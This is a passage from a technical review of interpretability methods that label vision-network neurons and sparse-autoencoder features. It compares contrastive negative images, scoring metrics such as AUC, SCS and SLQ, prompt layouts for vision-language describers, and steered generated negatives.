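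The 80% and 20% limits were ad hoc, as Dalal and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier paper by the same group, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, compares three other rules:

- positives at 50% of the maximum or more, and negatives below 50%
- positives at 50% or more, and negatives at exactly zero
- positives anywhere above zero, and negatives at exactly zero

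The paper concludes that the choice of rule makes little difference to how often pictures of the resulting concepts activate the unit. But 21 of the 29 units were activated by over 90% or under 1% of the pictures under every rule, which left little room for a difference to appear. One of the other eight fell from 54% under the first rule to 38% under the third.

None of these rules requires the negatives to resemble the positives, and neither does the definition in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), which uses the same kind of search. Some negatives will be similar by chance, especially because the ten scene types share many objects. But the negatives for the crosswalk unit can include any number of bathrooms and bedrooms. Neither crosswalks nor roads appear in those images, so they make "cross walk" and "road" look equally good as explanations.

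The crosswalk unit also activated for some of the new pictures from searches for "central reservation", "road and car" and "fire hydrant", and Dalal and colleagues suspect that it responds to other parts of a road. They also noticed plants in several of these pictures. "Bushes, bush" had been the third-best expression, with a coverage of 0.993, only 0.001 behind "cross walk". Of the pictures for "bushes, bush", 48% activated the unit. If street scenes with bushes and no crossing barely activated the unit, they would have separated the two labels far more clearly than another picture of a bathroom.

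## How the accuracy of a label is scored

A label can fit the images it came from by accident. Testing it on new images, like the ones Dalal and colleagues searched for, is therefore stricter than using the images FALCON's raters saw. Most of the evidence for contrastive labelling comes from four automatic versions of this test. Diffusion Mean Activation (DMA) and AUC use images generated from the label, while the Simulation Correlation Score (SCS) and Semantic Label Quality (SLQ) use existing images.

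### Generating pictures from the label

The generated-image tests come from *CoSy*, which by default generates the images with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and uses ordinary photographs as the control set.

Bouanani and colleagues use this procedure for two scores. If $g_1, \dots, g_M$ are the generated pictures, $a_i$ is the unit's activation and $\mathcal{X}$ is the probe dataset, then

$$\text{DMA}_i = \frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_i(g_m)}{\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} a_i(x)}.$$

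A DMA of 0.4 means that the label's pictures activate the unit, on average, 40% as strongly as the probe dataset's most activating image. That single image may be an outlier. If one odd photograph produces an activation of 8 and good examples of the concept produce about 4, the right label scores only 0.5. Comparing two labels for the same unit avoids this problem, because both scores are divided by the same maximum.

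AUC is the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph, with ties counted as half. With control photographs $r_1, \dots, r_N$,

$$\text{AUC}_i = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \mathbf{1}[a_i(g_m) > a_i(r_n)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i(g_m) = a_i(r_n)] \Big).$$

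Bouanani and colleagues use 500 random photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, as the control set. A score of 1 means that every generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than every photograph, and a score of 0.5 is what chance would produce.

AUC depends only on the order of the activations, not their size. This makes high scores easy to get for SAE features, which are zero for nearly all ordinary photographs. If every generated picture activated a feature at just 1% of its maximum, the AUC would still be close to 1.

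*CoSy* checks its score on units in the output layer, where the right label is the class name. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in all four models, while random class names had between 0.44 and 0.49. The score clearly separates right labels from unrelated ones, but a random class name is a much easier mistake to catch than "cat" for a carton unit.

The test also depends on what the generator can draw. MILAN often produces labels that are hard to draw, such as "white areas", and *CoSy* suggests that this contributed to MILAN's low scores. For the skin images, Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable generator, so they could report only SCS. A generator may also add concepts that commonly occur with the one in the label. If it tends to put spiders in webs, the wrong label "spider" could score well for a neuron that detects webs.

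### Comparing the label with existing images

SCS measures whether the unit's activation rises and falls with how well the label fits each image. Oikarinen and Weng proposed it along with Linear Explanations, a labelling method that fits the unit's whole range of activations. A model called SigLIP, which embeds images and text much as CLIP does, estimates the fit. For held-out images $x_1, \dots, x_J$ and a label $t$,

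$$u_j = \sigma\big(\cos(\phi(x_j), \phi(t))\big), \qquad \text{SCS}_i = \text{corr}\big(\{a_i(x_j)\}, \{u_j\}\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the SigLIP embedding, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and corr is the Pearson correlation.

Even a perfect label can have a low SCS if the concept is rare. Suppose a unit is active, always at the same strength, on only the one image in 1,000 that shows its concept. Suppose also that the cosine similarity is on average 0.10 higher for images with the concept than for images without it, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. The correlation is then only about 0.16, because most of the variation in $u_j$ comes from small random differences among the images without the concept. SCS is therefore more useful for comparing labels than as an absolute grade.

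SLQ is the score that Meissen and colleagues adapted from work on language models. GPT-4.1, a multimodal model, receives the label and a series of held-out images and answers 1 or 0 for whether the concept is present in each. If TP is the number of active images it accepts, FP the number of inactive images it accepts and FN the number of active images it rejects, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

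Low precision means the label is too broad, and low recall means it is too narrow. However, the published figures do not seem to follow these formulas. The label "Old Wooden Interior Background" has a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43, but F1 should always lie between precision and recall.

The published scores make sense if each one is the average of a score for active images and the same score for inactive images. With 100 images of each kind, a label that accepts 10 active images and no inactive ones would then get a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.44, and so would a label that accepts all 100 active images and 90 inactive ones. If this reading is right, the published precision and recall can't show whether a label is too narrow or too broad.

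The sampling also makes broad labels look better than they are. Meissen and colleagues use equal numbers of active and inactive images, up to 100 of each, partly to save money. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of images, and a label fits all of those and an equal number of inactive ones. The label's precision over the whole dataset is 0.5. In a sample of 100 active and 100 inactive images, only about one inactive image fits the label, so the precision is about 0.99.

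### Scoring "komondor" against "dog"

The table below scores three labels for an invented unit. The unit's activation, as a fraction of its maximum, is 0.9 for komondors, 0.3 for other dogs and 0.05 for random images without dogs. The last column gives the correlation between the unit's activations and the answers of a judge that applies each label perfectly to 10,000 real images. Ten of these images show komondors (one on a beach), 1,190 show other dogs and the rest show no dogs. ImageNet has a similar share of dog images.

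| Label | AUC against random images | DMA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| komondor | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| dog | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| komondor on a beach | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

AUC is the same for all three labels because any image of a dog activates the unit more than a random image does. If 12% of the random images showed dogs, as in the dataset of 10,000, "dog" would still have an AUC of 0.94.

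DMA separates "dog" from "komondor", assuming the generator draws ordinary dogs for "dog". But it gives "komondor on a beach" the same score as "komondor", although the beach has nothing to do with the unit. DMA only measures the response to pictures that fit the label, so it can't detect activating images that the label leaves out.

The correlation is lower for the beach label, as it should be, but it is by far the highest for "dog", because the unit responds moderately to 1,190 other dogs, which outweigh the ten komondors. "Dog" arguably describes the unit's whole range better, while "komondor" better describes its strongest responses. If other dogs activated the unit no more than random images did, the correlations would be 1.00 for "komondor" and 0.09 for "dog".

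Contrastive negatives are meant to help the describer choose between labels like "dog" and "komondor". A test that uses random control images probably barely measures this main benefit, though that inference has not been measured. For a komondor neuron, if the control images were other dogs, the AUC would be 1.00 for "komondor" and 0.50 for "dog". None of the four scores requires control images that are similar to the activating ones.

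### Tests with labels made too narrow or too broad

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 metrics can detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. They started with a list of the images that fit a unit's correct concept. To imitate a label that is too narrow, they removed a random half of the list. To imitate one that is too broad, they added random images to the original list to double its length. The table gives the share of units for which each metric's score fell by more than 0.001.

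| Metric | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, as in *CoSy* | 52.81% | 99.99% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.81% | 99.34% |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% |
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% |

The mean activation difference is the unit's average response to images that fit the label minus its average response to the rest. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test this measure, but it should also do poorly on labels that are too narrow, because removing a random half of the images that fit leaves their average about the same. They argue that tests on generated images are inherently biased towards narrow labels, because the prompts label only the generated images, not the ordinary photographs that also fit.

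AUC easily passed the test for broad labels, which seems to conflict with the komondor example, but the two add different images. The test adds random images, which barely activate the unit, so a perfect AUC falls to about 0.75 if they make up half of the list. The example adds other dogs, which still activate the unit more than the controls do. Oikarinen and colleagues also repeated the test with real broader categories and found nearly the same results, so ties like the one in the example may be uncommon. But their test counts any drop above 0.001 as a success, and a drop that small would not show in a published average.

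Correlation passes only when the images are a uniform sample. When half the images came from the most activating ones and half were random, correlation detected overly broad labels for only 60.26% of units. SLQ uses a different sampling scheme, but it also includes too few of the inactive images that a broad label fits.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each metric ranks correct labels above wrong ones for units with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81, *CoSy*'s AUC 0.76 and the mean activation difference 0.70. These results support using correlation in SCS, although SCS also depends on how accurately SigLIP judges the images.

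These biases matter for contrastive methods, which are meant to produce more specific labels. DMA and AUC do not penalize a label for being too specific, so an improvement on them is more convincing if SCS or F1 also improves.

### How much room a high AUC leaves

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) finds labels by trial and error. A language model proposes a label, SDXL makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the label's score. The language model uses the scores so far to propose the next label. After ten rounds, it tries once to write a more general summary.

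The resulting labels had an average AUC between 0.93 and 0.97 on each of six networks, and 0.95 overall. Another method could therefore raise the overall average by at most 0.05, even if its labels were much more specific. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that AUC "frequently saturates", which is one reason they use the average activation to guide the search.

Part of this success may come from using SDXL for both the search and the test. When FLUX.1 replaced SDXL in the search, the AUC fell but stayed above that of the other tools. The correlation with SigLIP's judgements, which involves no generated images, was about the same for both generators.

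That correlation averages only about 0.05 for the same labels that have an AUC of 0.95. Rare concepts can keep the correlation low even when the labels are good. The two scores also rank the tools differently. On a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, LINE had a higher AUC than Describe-and-Dissect (0.94 against 0.84) but a lower correlation (0.036 against 0.057). Both rankings were the same on a ResNet-18 trained on the same data.

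### Agreement is not correctness

A label can predict a unit's activation well and still name the wrong thing. Meissen and colleagues acknowledge this about SLQ and show it with a simple model. Let $\varphi$ be the F1 between the unit's activation and its true concept. Let $c$ be the probability that the wrong label fits an image that contains the true concept, and assume that the reverse probability is the same. If the unit's errors are independent of the overlap between the two concepts, both precision and recall for the wrong label are about $c\varphi$, so

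$$F_1 \approx c\,\varphi.$$

Suppose a carton unit has $\varphi = 0.95$, eight in nine cartons appear with a cat, and eight in nine cats appear with a carton. The label "cat" then scores 0.95 × 8/9 = 0.84. A unit that does respond to cats, but less reliably, could get the same score. If the describer had also proposed "carton", testing it would help, because it would score 0.95 on the carton unit. Adding cats without cartons to the test images would also help, because it would lower the precision of "cat" for the carton unit.

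Meissen and colleagues trained detectors for 14 known attributes of synthetic faces, such as eyeglasses and beards, and had GPT-4.1 label the detectors from images. The true names had an average F1 of 88.2% and the generated labels 85.2%. They take this as evidence that SLQ is a faithful measure. But the generated labels averaged only three points lower even though some were clearly wrong, such as "Dark/Black Lipstick" for red lipstick and "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)" for dark hair.

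### Asking people about more than the top images

People can judge the labels instead of SigLIP or GPT-4.1, but having them judge every image is expensive. In their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people check one label on the whole ImageNet validation set would cost about $600. They cut this to 72 cents by showing each of 90 images to two people. They mostly chose images likely to affect the correlation, then weighted the answers to correct for that choice. The expected error in the correlation was 12% to 16%, depending on how they combined the answers.

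The comparison covered five tools and 100 units from each of two networks. The table shows the average correlation between people's judgements and the units' activations.

| Tool | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect both rely on large language models, yet they did no better than simpler tools. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the two language-model tools focus on the most activating images and so produce labels too specific for weaker activations. They also found the quality of these labels less consistent. Of the five tools, only Linear Explanations was designed to fit the whole range of activations.

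The ranking largely agreed with the one from SigLIP's automatic judgements, which is encouraging for SCS. The two rankings were not fully independent, because SigLIP helped choose the images and, in one version of the analysis, combine people's answers. When the answers were combined without SigLIP, the ranking for one network, a vision transformer, still matched the automatic one exactly. For the other, a ResNet-50, Linear Explanations stayed first, but Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth to second.

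The raters were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that such a study may favour simpler labels over ones that require expert knowledge. For example, a rater who doesn't know what a komondor is can still judge "dog" correctly. The workers also made mistakes on familiar concepts, giving the wrong answer about 13% of the time in a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard".

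## Showing a vision-language model both sets of images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and generates text, so it can receive the positives and negatives together and generate a description of how they differ, whereas FALCON can only keep or delete words it has already collected. For the komondor unit, a vision-language model could reject "dog" as a label and still produce "dog with a corded coat".

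### The two prompts

Bouanani and colleagues show the model two 3 × 3 image grids for each unit, one with the nine most activating images and one with their contrastive negatives. They ask for exactly three visual concepts that appear in every image of the first grid and are absent from the second. Each concept can be an object, property, style or action, described in at most four words. For comparison, they show the model the first grid alone and ask for three concepts that all nine images share, with the same limits.

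Taken literally, this wording allows no exceptions. In the carton example, "cat" fails even the positives-only version because one of the nine positives has no cat. But "carton" fails the contrastive version if a single negative contains a half-hidden carton. A describer that allowed one exception would keep "carton" under the contrastive version, but it would also keep "cat" under the positives-only version.

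Asking for exactly three labels is also a drawback when only one concept separates the two grids, because the other two labels have to be rewordings of that concept, such as "cardboard box", or incidental differences. But these labels are only candidates, and a separate step can still reject the poor ones.

### Labels for 200 SAE features

Bouanani and colleagues tested both prompts on SAE features from the final layer of a CLIP model, with COCO photographs as the probe dataset. They compared six describers on the 200 features with the highest average activation. The describers were the 8-, 14- and 38-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, two generations of an open vision-language model. Each describer produced 600 labels per prompt.

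With the negatives, the average number of unique labels rose from 390 to 529 out of 600, and the average label length rose from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. SCS, the score based on correlation, rose significantly for all but one describer. InternVL3-38B gained the most, at over 18%. This is presumably a relative gain, which would take an SCS of 0.20 to about 0.24.

The SCS result is the one that matters for accuracy. The number of unique labels is weak evidence, because a describer that picked words at random from a dictionary would produce almost 600 of them, and some repetition is correct if several features respond to similar things. The prompt also encourages variety, since a describer that has to find three differences between two similar sets will often list minor ones. Length is also weak evidence, since a longer label such as "komondor on a beach" can be worse than "komondor".

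The labels also became 1.0% more similar to the positives and 0.6% less similar to the negatives in CLIP's embedding space. But the describer had just received these same images, so the change shows that it followed the instructions, which it could do without finding what activates the feature.

Two examples show what the negatives can add. One feature's positives are women in varied settings, and its negatives are mostly men. The positives-only labels were broader, describing things like what the people were doing, while the contrastive labels consistently centred on women. Another feature's positives are mostly Asian men in business attire, and with the negatives, the describers emphasised the men's Asian origin more. That is more specific than a label about clothes, but nine photographs can't rule out that the feature responds to something else the men share, such as the setting.

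The experiment didn't test a prompt with nine random negatives, so it can't show how much the similarity of the negatives contributed to the gain. Meissen and colleagues did compare random with similar negatives, and the similar ones did not perform better. The contrastive prompt also contains twice as many images as the positives-only prompt, which could account for some of the gain.

A describer also needs the vocabulary to express the difference. For skin images, the InternVL models tended to give generic, non-medical labels, so Bouanani and colleagues switched to GPT-5.2. One feature's positive images all contained hair. The best label from a prompt with only those images was "hair shafts present". The contrastive prompt added "dense scalp hairs", and two tools that choose among candidate labels then selected it.

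### How many images, and in what layout

Meissen and colleagues varied how they presented computer-generated faces, tissue slides from head and neck cancers, and satellite images of Europe. They mainly used GPT-4.1 to write the descriptions, and repeated the face experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. They asked for one concept instead of three, along with a reason for choosing it. The tables below give the average SLQ F1 in percent, where chance is about 50.

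| Images per set | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 57.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 53.4 |
| 8 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 57.5 |
| 16 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| 24 | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 | 59.9 |

More images help, but most of the gain comes from the first eight, so the nine per grid in the CSP experiment seem enough. GPT-4.1 improved only slightly when going from 8 to 16 images, which also makes it less likely that the contrastive prompt did better in that experiment just because it had more images.

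A rough calculation shows why very small sets do badly. Suppose an irrelevant property, such as a window in the background, appears in half of all images. With one image per set, there is a 25% chance that it appears in the positive image but not the negative one. With nine per set, the chance that it appears in at least seven positives and at most two negatives is 0.8%. A photograph could easily have a hundred such properties, so about one of them would look like a real difference to a describer that tolerates two exceptions per set. With 24 images per set and a similar tolerance (at least 19 positives and at most 5 negatives), the chance falls to about 1 in 90,000. Similar negatives should lower these chances further, because they tend to share the positives' irrelevant properties.

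The next table compares four layouts. "Pairs" means each positive is joined side by side with a negative, and "separate" means the images alternate without being joined.

| Layout | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grids | 59.9 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 59.0 |
| One grid, one row per set | 57.3 | 66.2 | 69.4 | 54.3 |
| Pairs | 56.9 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 50.1 |
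| Separate | 56.1 | 69.6 | 71.1 | 50.5 |

Differences of about a point are best treated as ties. The last row of the first table and the first row of the second seem to use the same setting, 24 images in two grids, but the scores for faces are 60.9 and 59.9. Meissen and colleagues calculated that the smallest detectable difference for faces is 0.6 points, but they repeated only the evaluation, not the labelling, and assumed five runs per method.

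Two grids worked best for faces, and separate images worked best for tissue and satellite images. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the concepts. The faces are aligned, so a describer can compare the same spot across a grid and notice glasses or a beard. Tissue and satellite images vary too much for comparing positions to help. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why pairs did worse than two grids for faces, since aligned faces should be easiest to compare side by side.

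The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. With two grids, the model is told to compare the groups. With separate images, it is told to focus on the most noticeable change between two images and to name what is present "on the left" and missing "on the right", although nothing is on the left or right. The single grid has a different disadvantage, because GPT-4.1 shrinks pictures wider than 2,048 pixels. That width fits eight images of 256 pixels, so the images in a row of 24 would have to be much smaller.

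The layout mattered most for Qwen3-VL, the weaker describer. Its labels for faces were no better than chance on average with pairs or separate images, but nearly as good as GPT-4.1's with two grids. This supports using two grids for the InternVL models, though the comparison did not include those models or COCO photographs.

### Which positives to show

Meissen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the positive images. The usual way takes the images that activate the unit most, and the other draws at random from a wider range of images that activate it. These are the results with GPT-4.1.

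| Positives come from | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% of activating images | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Top 60% | 61.2 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| Top 50% | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Top 20% | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Top 10% | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| The most activating images only | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

For faces, labels improved with stronger activations almost to the top of the range. For tissue, the range made little difference until the describer received only the most extreme images, when labels scored about six points below the best setting. Satellite images showed a similar drop. The selection rule from *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, which takes the most activating images and keeps those most similar to each other, did about as badly on tissue and satellite images.

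Meissen and colleagues give two reasons. The most activating real images are often outliers. For example, a feature for weakly stained tissue may respond most to empty slides, which are technically unstained but contain no tissue. The most activating images are also less varied, so it is harder to tell which of their shared properties matters. The computer-generated faces come from a controlled process that produces few outliers.

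The scoring probably favours the wider ranges too. SLQ counts an image as active if the SAE feature's activation is above zero, so a label has to fit weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones.

This is a reason to doubt the usual practice, including the use of the nine top images in the CSP prompts. One could easily draw the nine positives from, say, the upper half of the activating images and then find a contrastive negative for each. It is unclear whether that would improve labels for everyday photographs, since the best range was much narrower for faces than for satellite images.

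### Comparing captions instead of images

A describer can also turn each image into text and leave the comparison to a language model, as Describe-and-Dissect does with the positives. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, apply this approach to 643 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. They argue that vision-language models are poor at comparing many images at once, while language models are good at finding what many texts have in common.

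The images are chosen using a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts a biological neuron's response to any picture. The network processes 1.2 million ImageNet images, and the 15 most activating and 15 least activating are kept for each neuron. Gemini 3.0 Pro writes a detailed paragraph about each of these images, covering colours, textures, positions and lighting. It then uses these captions to write one description of what activates the neuron and another of what suppresses it.

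The 15 least activating images are not contrastive negatives, because they need not resemble the positives. Many of these neurons are active even without a preferred image, so some images can lower their activity, and those images tend to look alike. The least activating images are therefore not a random sample, whereas for a typical SAE feature they would be. Lad and colleagues use them only for neurons with this baseline activity.

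It is also doubtful that the language model compares the two sets. Lad and colleagues describe the step as finding features that distinguish them, but their published prompt covers only activating images, and they say in a figure caption that they summarise each set separately. If so, the step produces a description of each set rather than a description of how the sets differ.

To test a description, they have Gemini turn it into 15 image prompts and Imagen 4.0 generate the images. They rotate, shift and resize each image to find the version with the strongest predicted effect on the neuron, and do the same with random photographs as a control. The table gives the share of neurons whose responses to the generated images reached the top or bottom of their range of responses to ImageNet. V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, where neurons respond to things like edges, and V4 is a later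 area where they respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

| Area and target | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, top 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, bottom 1% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, bottom 1% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

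The control may be too weak. According to the table's caption, a neuron counts if the best of the 15 pictures for its description reaches the target. One random photograph in 20 reaches the top 5% by definition, so the best of 15 would get there for about 54% of neurons, even without any rotation. The reported 8% to 9% suggests that the control used fewer photographs or a different scoring rule. Most of the descriptions still do far better than 54%. The exception is suppression in V1, where the rate is only slightly higher, at 56.6%. Its rate for the bottom 1% is 47.8%, though, well above the 14% expected by chance.

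Like DMA, the test can't detect irrelevant detail, which is a concern because these descriptions are paragraphs that specify backgrounds and sizes. All the responses are predictions from the digital twin, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the pictures to a monkey. They also don't compare using captions with showing Gemini the images directly, so the case for using captions is based on other research into the weaknesses of vision-language models.

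### Units that respond when something is missing

Asking a model what is present in the positives and absent from the negatives assumes that the unit responds to something in the image. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study units that also respond to the absence of something. They say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation.

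A network can build such a unit from a positive connection to one detector and a negative connection to another. Suppose $p$ is 1 when the image contains a long-haired dog, $q$ is 1 when it contains the snout of a Leonberger (a large, long-haired breed), and the unit's activation is

$$z = \max(0,\; 2p - 3q).$$

| Image | $p$ | $q$ | $2p - 3q$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border Collie | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
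| Leonberger | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positives for this invented unit are long-haired dogs other than Leonbergers, and a similarity search for inactive images would return Leonbergers. "Long-haired dog" is half of the right answer, but it describes both sets, so a describer that follows the contrastive prompt has to reject it. The other half, "no Leonberger", refers to something absent from the positives. The describer could give an incidental difference instead, such as coat colour, while the positives-only prompt would at least have allowed "long-haired dog". Hesse and colleagues did not test contrastive prompts, but this follows from the prompt's wording.

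They show that ordinary training can produce such a unit. They trained a tiny classifier to separate images that contain a green pixel from images that don't, with 8 to 12 pixels of other colours in both. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive connection to the channel for red and blue and a negative one to the channel for green. The image patches that activate this output most show only red and blue pixels, which appear in both classes and so don't distinguish them.

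Large image classifiers have such units too. For each unit in a network's last layer before the classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 most activating images and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, an older convolutional network, random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen because they activated the unit least lowered it to 0.94. In a ResNet-50, random patches lowered the average from 0.18 to 0.16, and the least activating ones lowered it to 0.03. The effect in a vision transformer was in the same direction but looks smaller.

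They also looked at individual ResNet-50 channels that matter for particular classes. One that responds to Border Collies has Leonbergers among its least activating patches, and the other examples they show also involve closely related classes. They chose these examples by eye, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is. If it is common, it is a problem for contrastive prompting, which is supposed to be most useful for these fine distinctions.

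Missing such a unit can leave a serious flaw in a model undetected. Some photographs of harmless skin lesions contain colourful patches, and a classifier can learn to rely on them. Hesse and colleagues reproduced this by adding a patch to every benign training image, then used a standard method to stop the model from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The model recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of cancer. When they penalised this shortcut as well, it recognised 43% of malignant lesions with a patch.

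A simple remedy for labelling is to also ask the describer what the negatives share that the positives lack. For the dog unit the answer should be "Leonberger", and for a unit that detects malignant lesions by the missing patch, it should be "colourful patch". The similarity search helps because it picks out the Leonbergers rather than the bridges among the many images with zero activation. The two also differ in the unit's value before negative numbers are set to zero, which is −1 for the Leonberger and 0 for the bridge.

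The answer to the swapped question would still need a test, since the negatives may share something that doesn't affect the unit. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas labels units with expressions such as "A and not B" by checking where concepts and activations overlap. When Hesse and colleagues pasted patches of B into the activating images, the average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, almost the same as the 2.53 for random patches. In most of those cases, B was probably just rare where the unit was active.

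## Which negatives help, and what they cost

In a paper for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Meissen and colleagues at Microsoft Research compared random negatives with similar real images on the faces, tissue slides and satellite images described earlier. Random negatives gave better labels on all three datasets, the opposite of what should happen if contrastive negatives work as intended. With GPT-4.1 as the describer, similar real images even gave worse labels than no negatives.

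### Steering a vector away from the concept

Both the similar and the generated negatives in this comparison start from a vector $z$, which the model under study computes for an image. The SAE feature has a direction $v$, and in the simplest case its activation is the dot product $a(z) = v \cdot z$. Meissen and colleagues change this activation to a chosen target $a^*$ by moving the vector along $v$:

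$$z^* = z + \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,\big(a^* - a(z)\big).$$

Researchers call this steering. If $v = (2, 0)$ and $z = (3, 1)$, the activation is 6. Lowering it to 1 gives $z^* = (3, 1) + (2, 0) \times (1 - 6)/4 = (0.5, 1)$. The second number stays the same because steering changes only the part of $z$ that lies along $v$.

The target for the similar negatives comes from the activations of inactive images. If the positives come from the top 10% of active images, the target is the 95th percentile of the inactive images' activations, just on the inactive side of the threshold.

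The steered vector $z^*$ doesn't belong to any real image, so Meissen and colleagues used two methods to find the closest real one. The first picks the image whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to $z^*$. The second picks the image whose activations across all the SAE features are closest to those of $z^*$.

The generated negatives come from a diffusion model called ConceptDecoder. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in many small steps. ConceptDecoder also takes an image vector as input and learns to produce a picture that matches it. Meissen and colleagues steer each starting vector twice, once to a high activation and once to a low one, and generate a picture from each steered vector. The describer therefore receives generated positives as well as generated negatives.

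Nobody has to guess the concept in order to leave it out, because steering needs only the feature's direction, not a word for it.

### The scores

The table gives the average SLQ F1 in percent. The last row is the smallest difference that Meissen and colleagues consider detectable.

| Negatives | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
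| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar, by feature activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar, by image vector | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |
| Smallest detectable difference | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Similar real images scored 4.3 to 8.2 points below random ones, which is far too much to be noise. The benefit of random negatives over none was less consistent. It was 14 points for Qwen3-VL, which was barely better than chance without negatives, but only 0.6 points for tissue, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

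Generated negatives scored highest only on faces with GPT-4.1, by 1.3 points. With Qwen3-VL, also on faces, they scored 2.2 points below random ones. The 1.3-point lead is doubtful because the detectable difference of 0.6 assumes five runs per method, and the same formula gives about 1.3 for a single run. An earlier experiment on faces also scored 65.0, while the random row, apparently with the same settings, scored 65.9.

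The settings may have favoured random negatives too. Meissen and colleagues chose the layout and the range of positives in separate experiments, probably with random negatives, and then used the best settings for every row. Each generated negative matches one particular positive, so generated negatives might have done better if each pair had been shown side by side, but the face comparison used two separate grids.

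Across the 512 face features, generated and random negatives often succeeded on different ones. These are the numbers of features whose labels scored above 75% with GPT-4.1:

| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| Both types succeeded | 116 |
| Only random succeeded | 60 |
| Only generated succeeded | 54 |
| Neither succeeded | 281 |

By this count, random negatives did slightly better, with 176 successes against 170. Taking the higher score for each feature raises the average to 72.1%, from 67.2% for generated negatives alone. Some of that gain is luck, because the higher of two noisy scores will be greater on average than either score alone, even if the methods are equally good. A fair test would choose the better label for each feature on one set of images and score it on another.

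Switching from random to generated negatives raised the average for the 14 known face attributes from 85.2% to 87.5%, close to the 88.2% for the true names. But with so few attributes, a 32-point improvement on one of them could account for the whole difference.

Meissen and colleagues also used generated negatives to label face features from four other image models. The average F1 was 69.2% for SigLIP, 67.3% for CLIP, 67.0% for SigLIP2 and 64.0% for DINOv2, compared with 67.2% for DINOv3, the model in the main experiment. The method therefore works for several models. But Meissen and colleagues report no scores with random negatives for the other four, so we can't tell whether generating negatives was worth the effort for those models.

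### Local and global concepts

Meissen and colleagues think generated negatives suit concepts that are local and can be added or removed, such as glasses and hats. Many features in tissue and satellite images are global, such as "dense cellular architecture" or "open water". Removing open water from a satellite image means replacing most of the picture, and it is unclear what should replace it.

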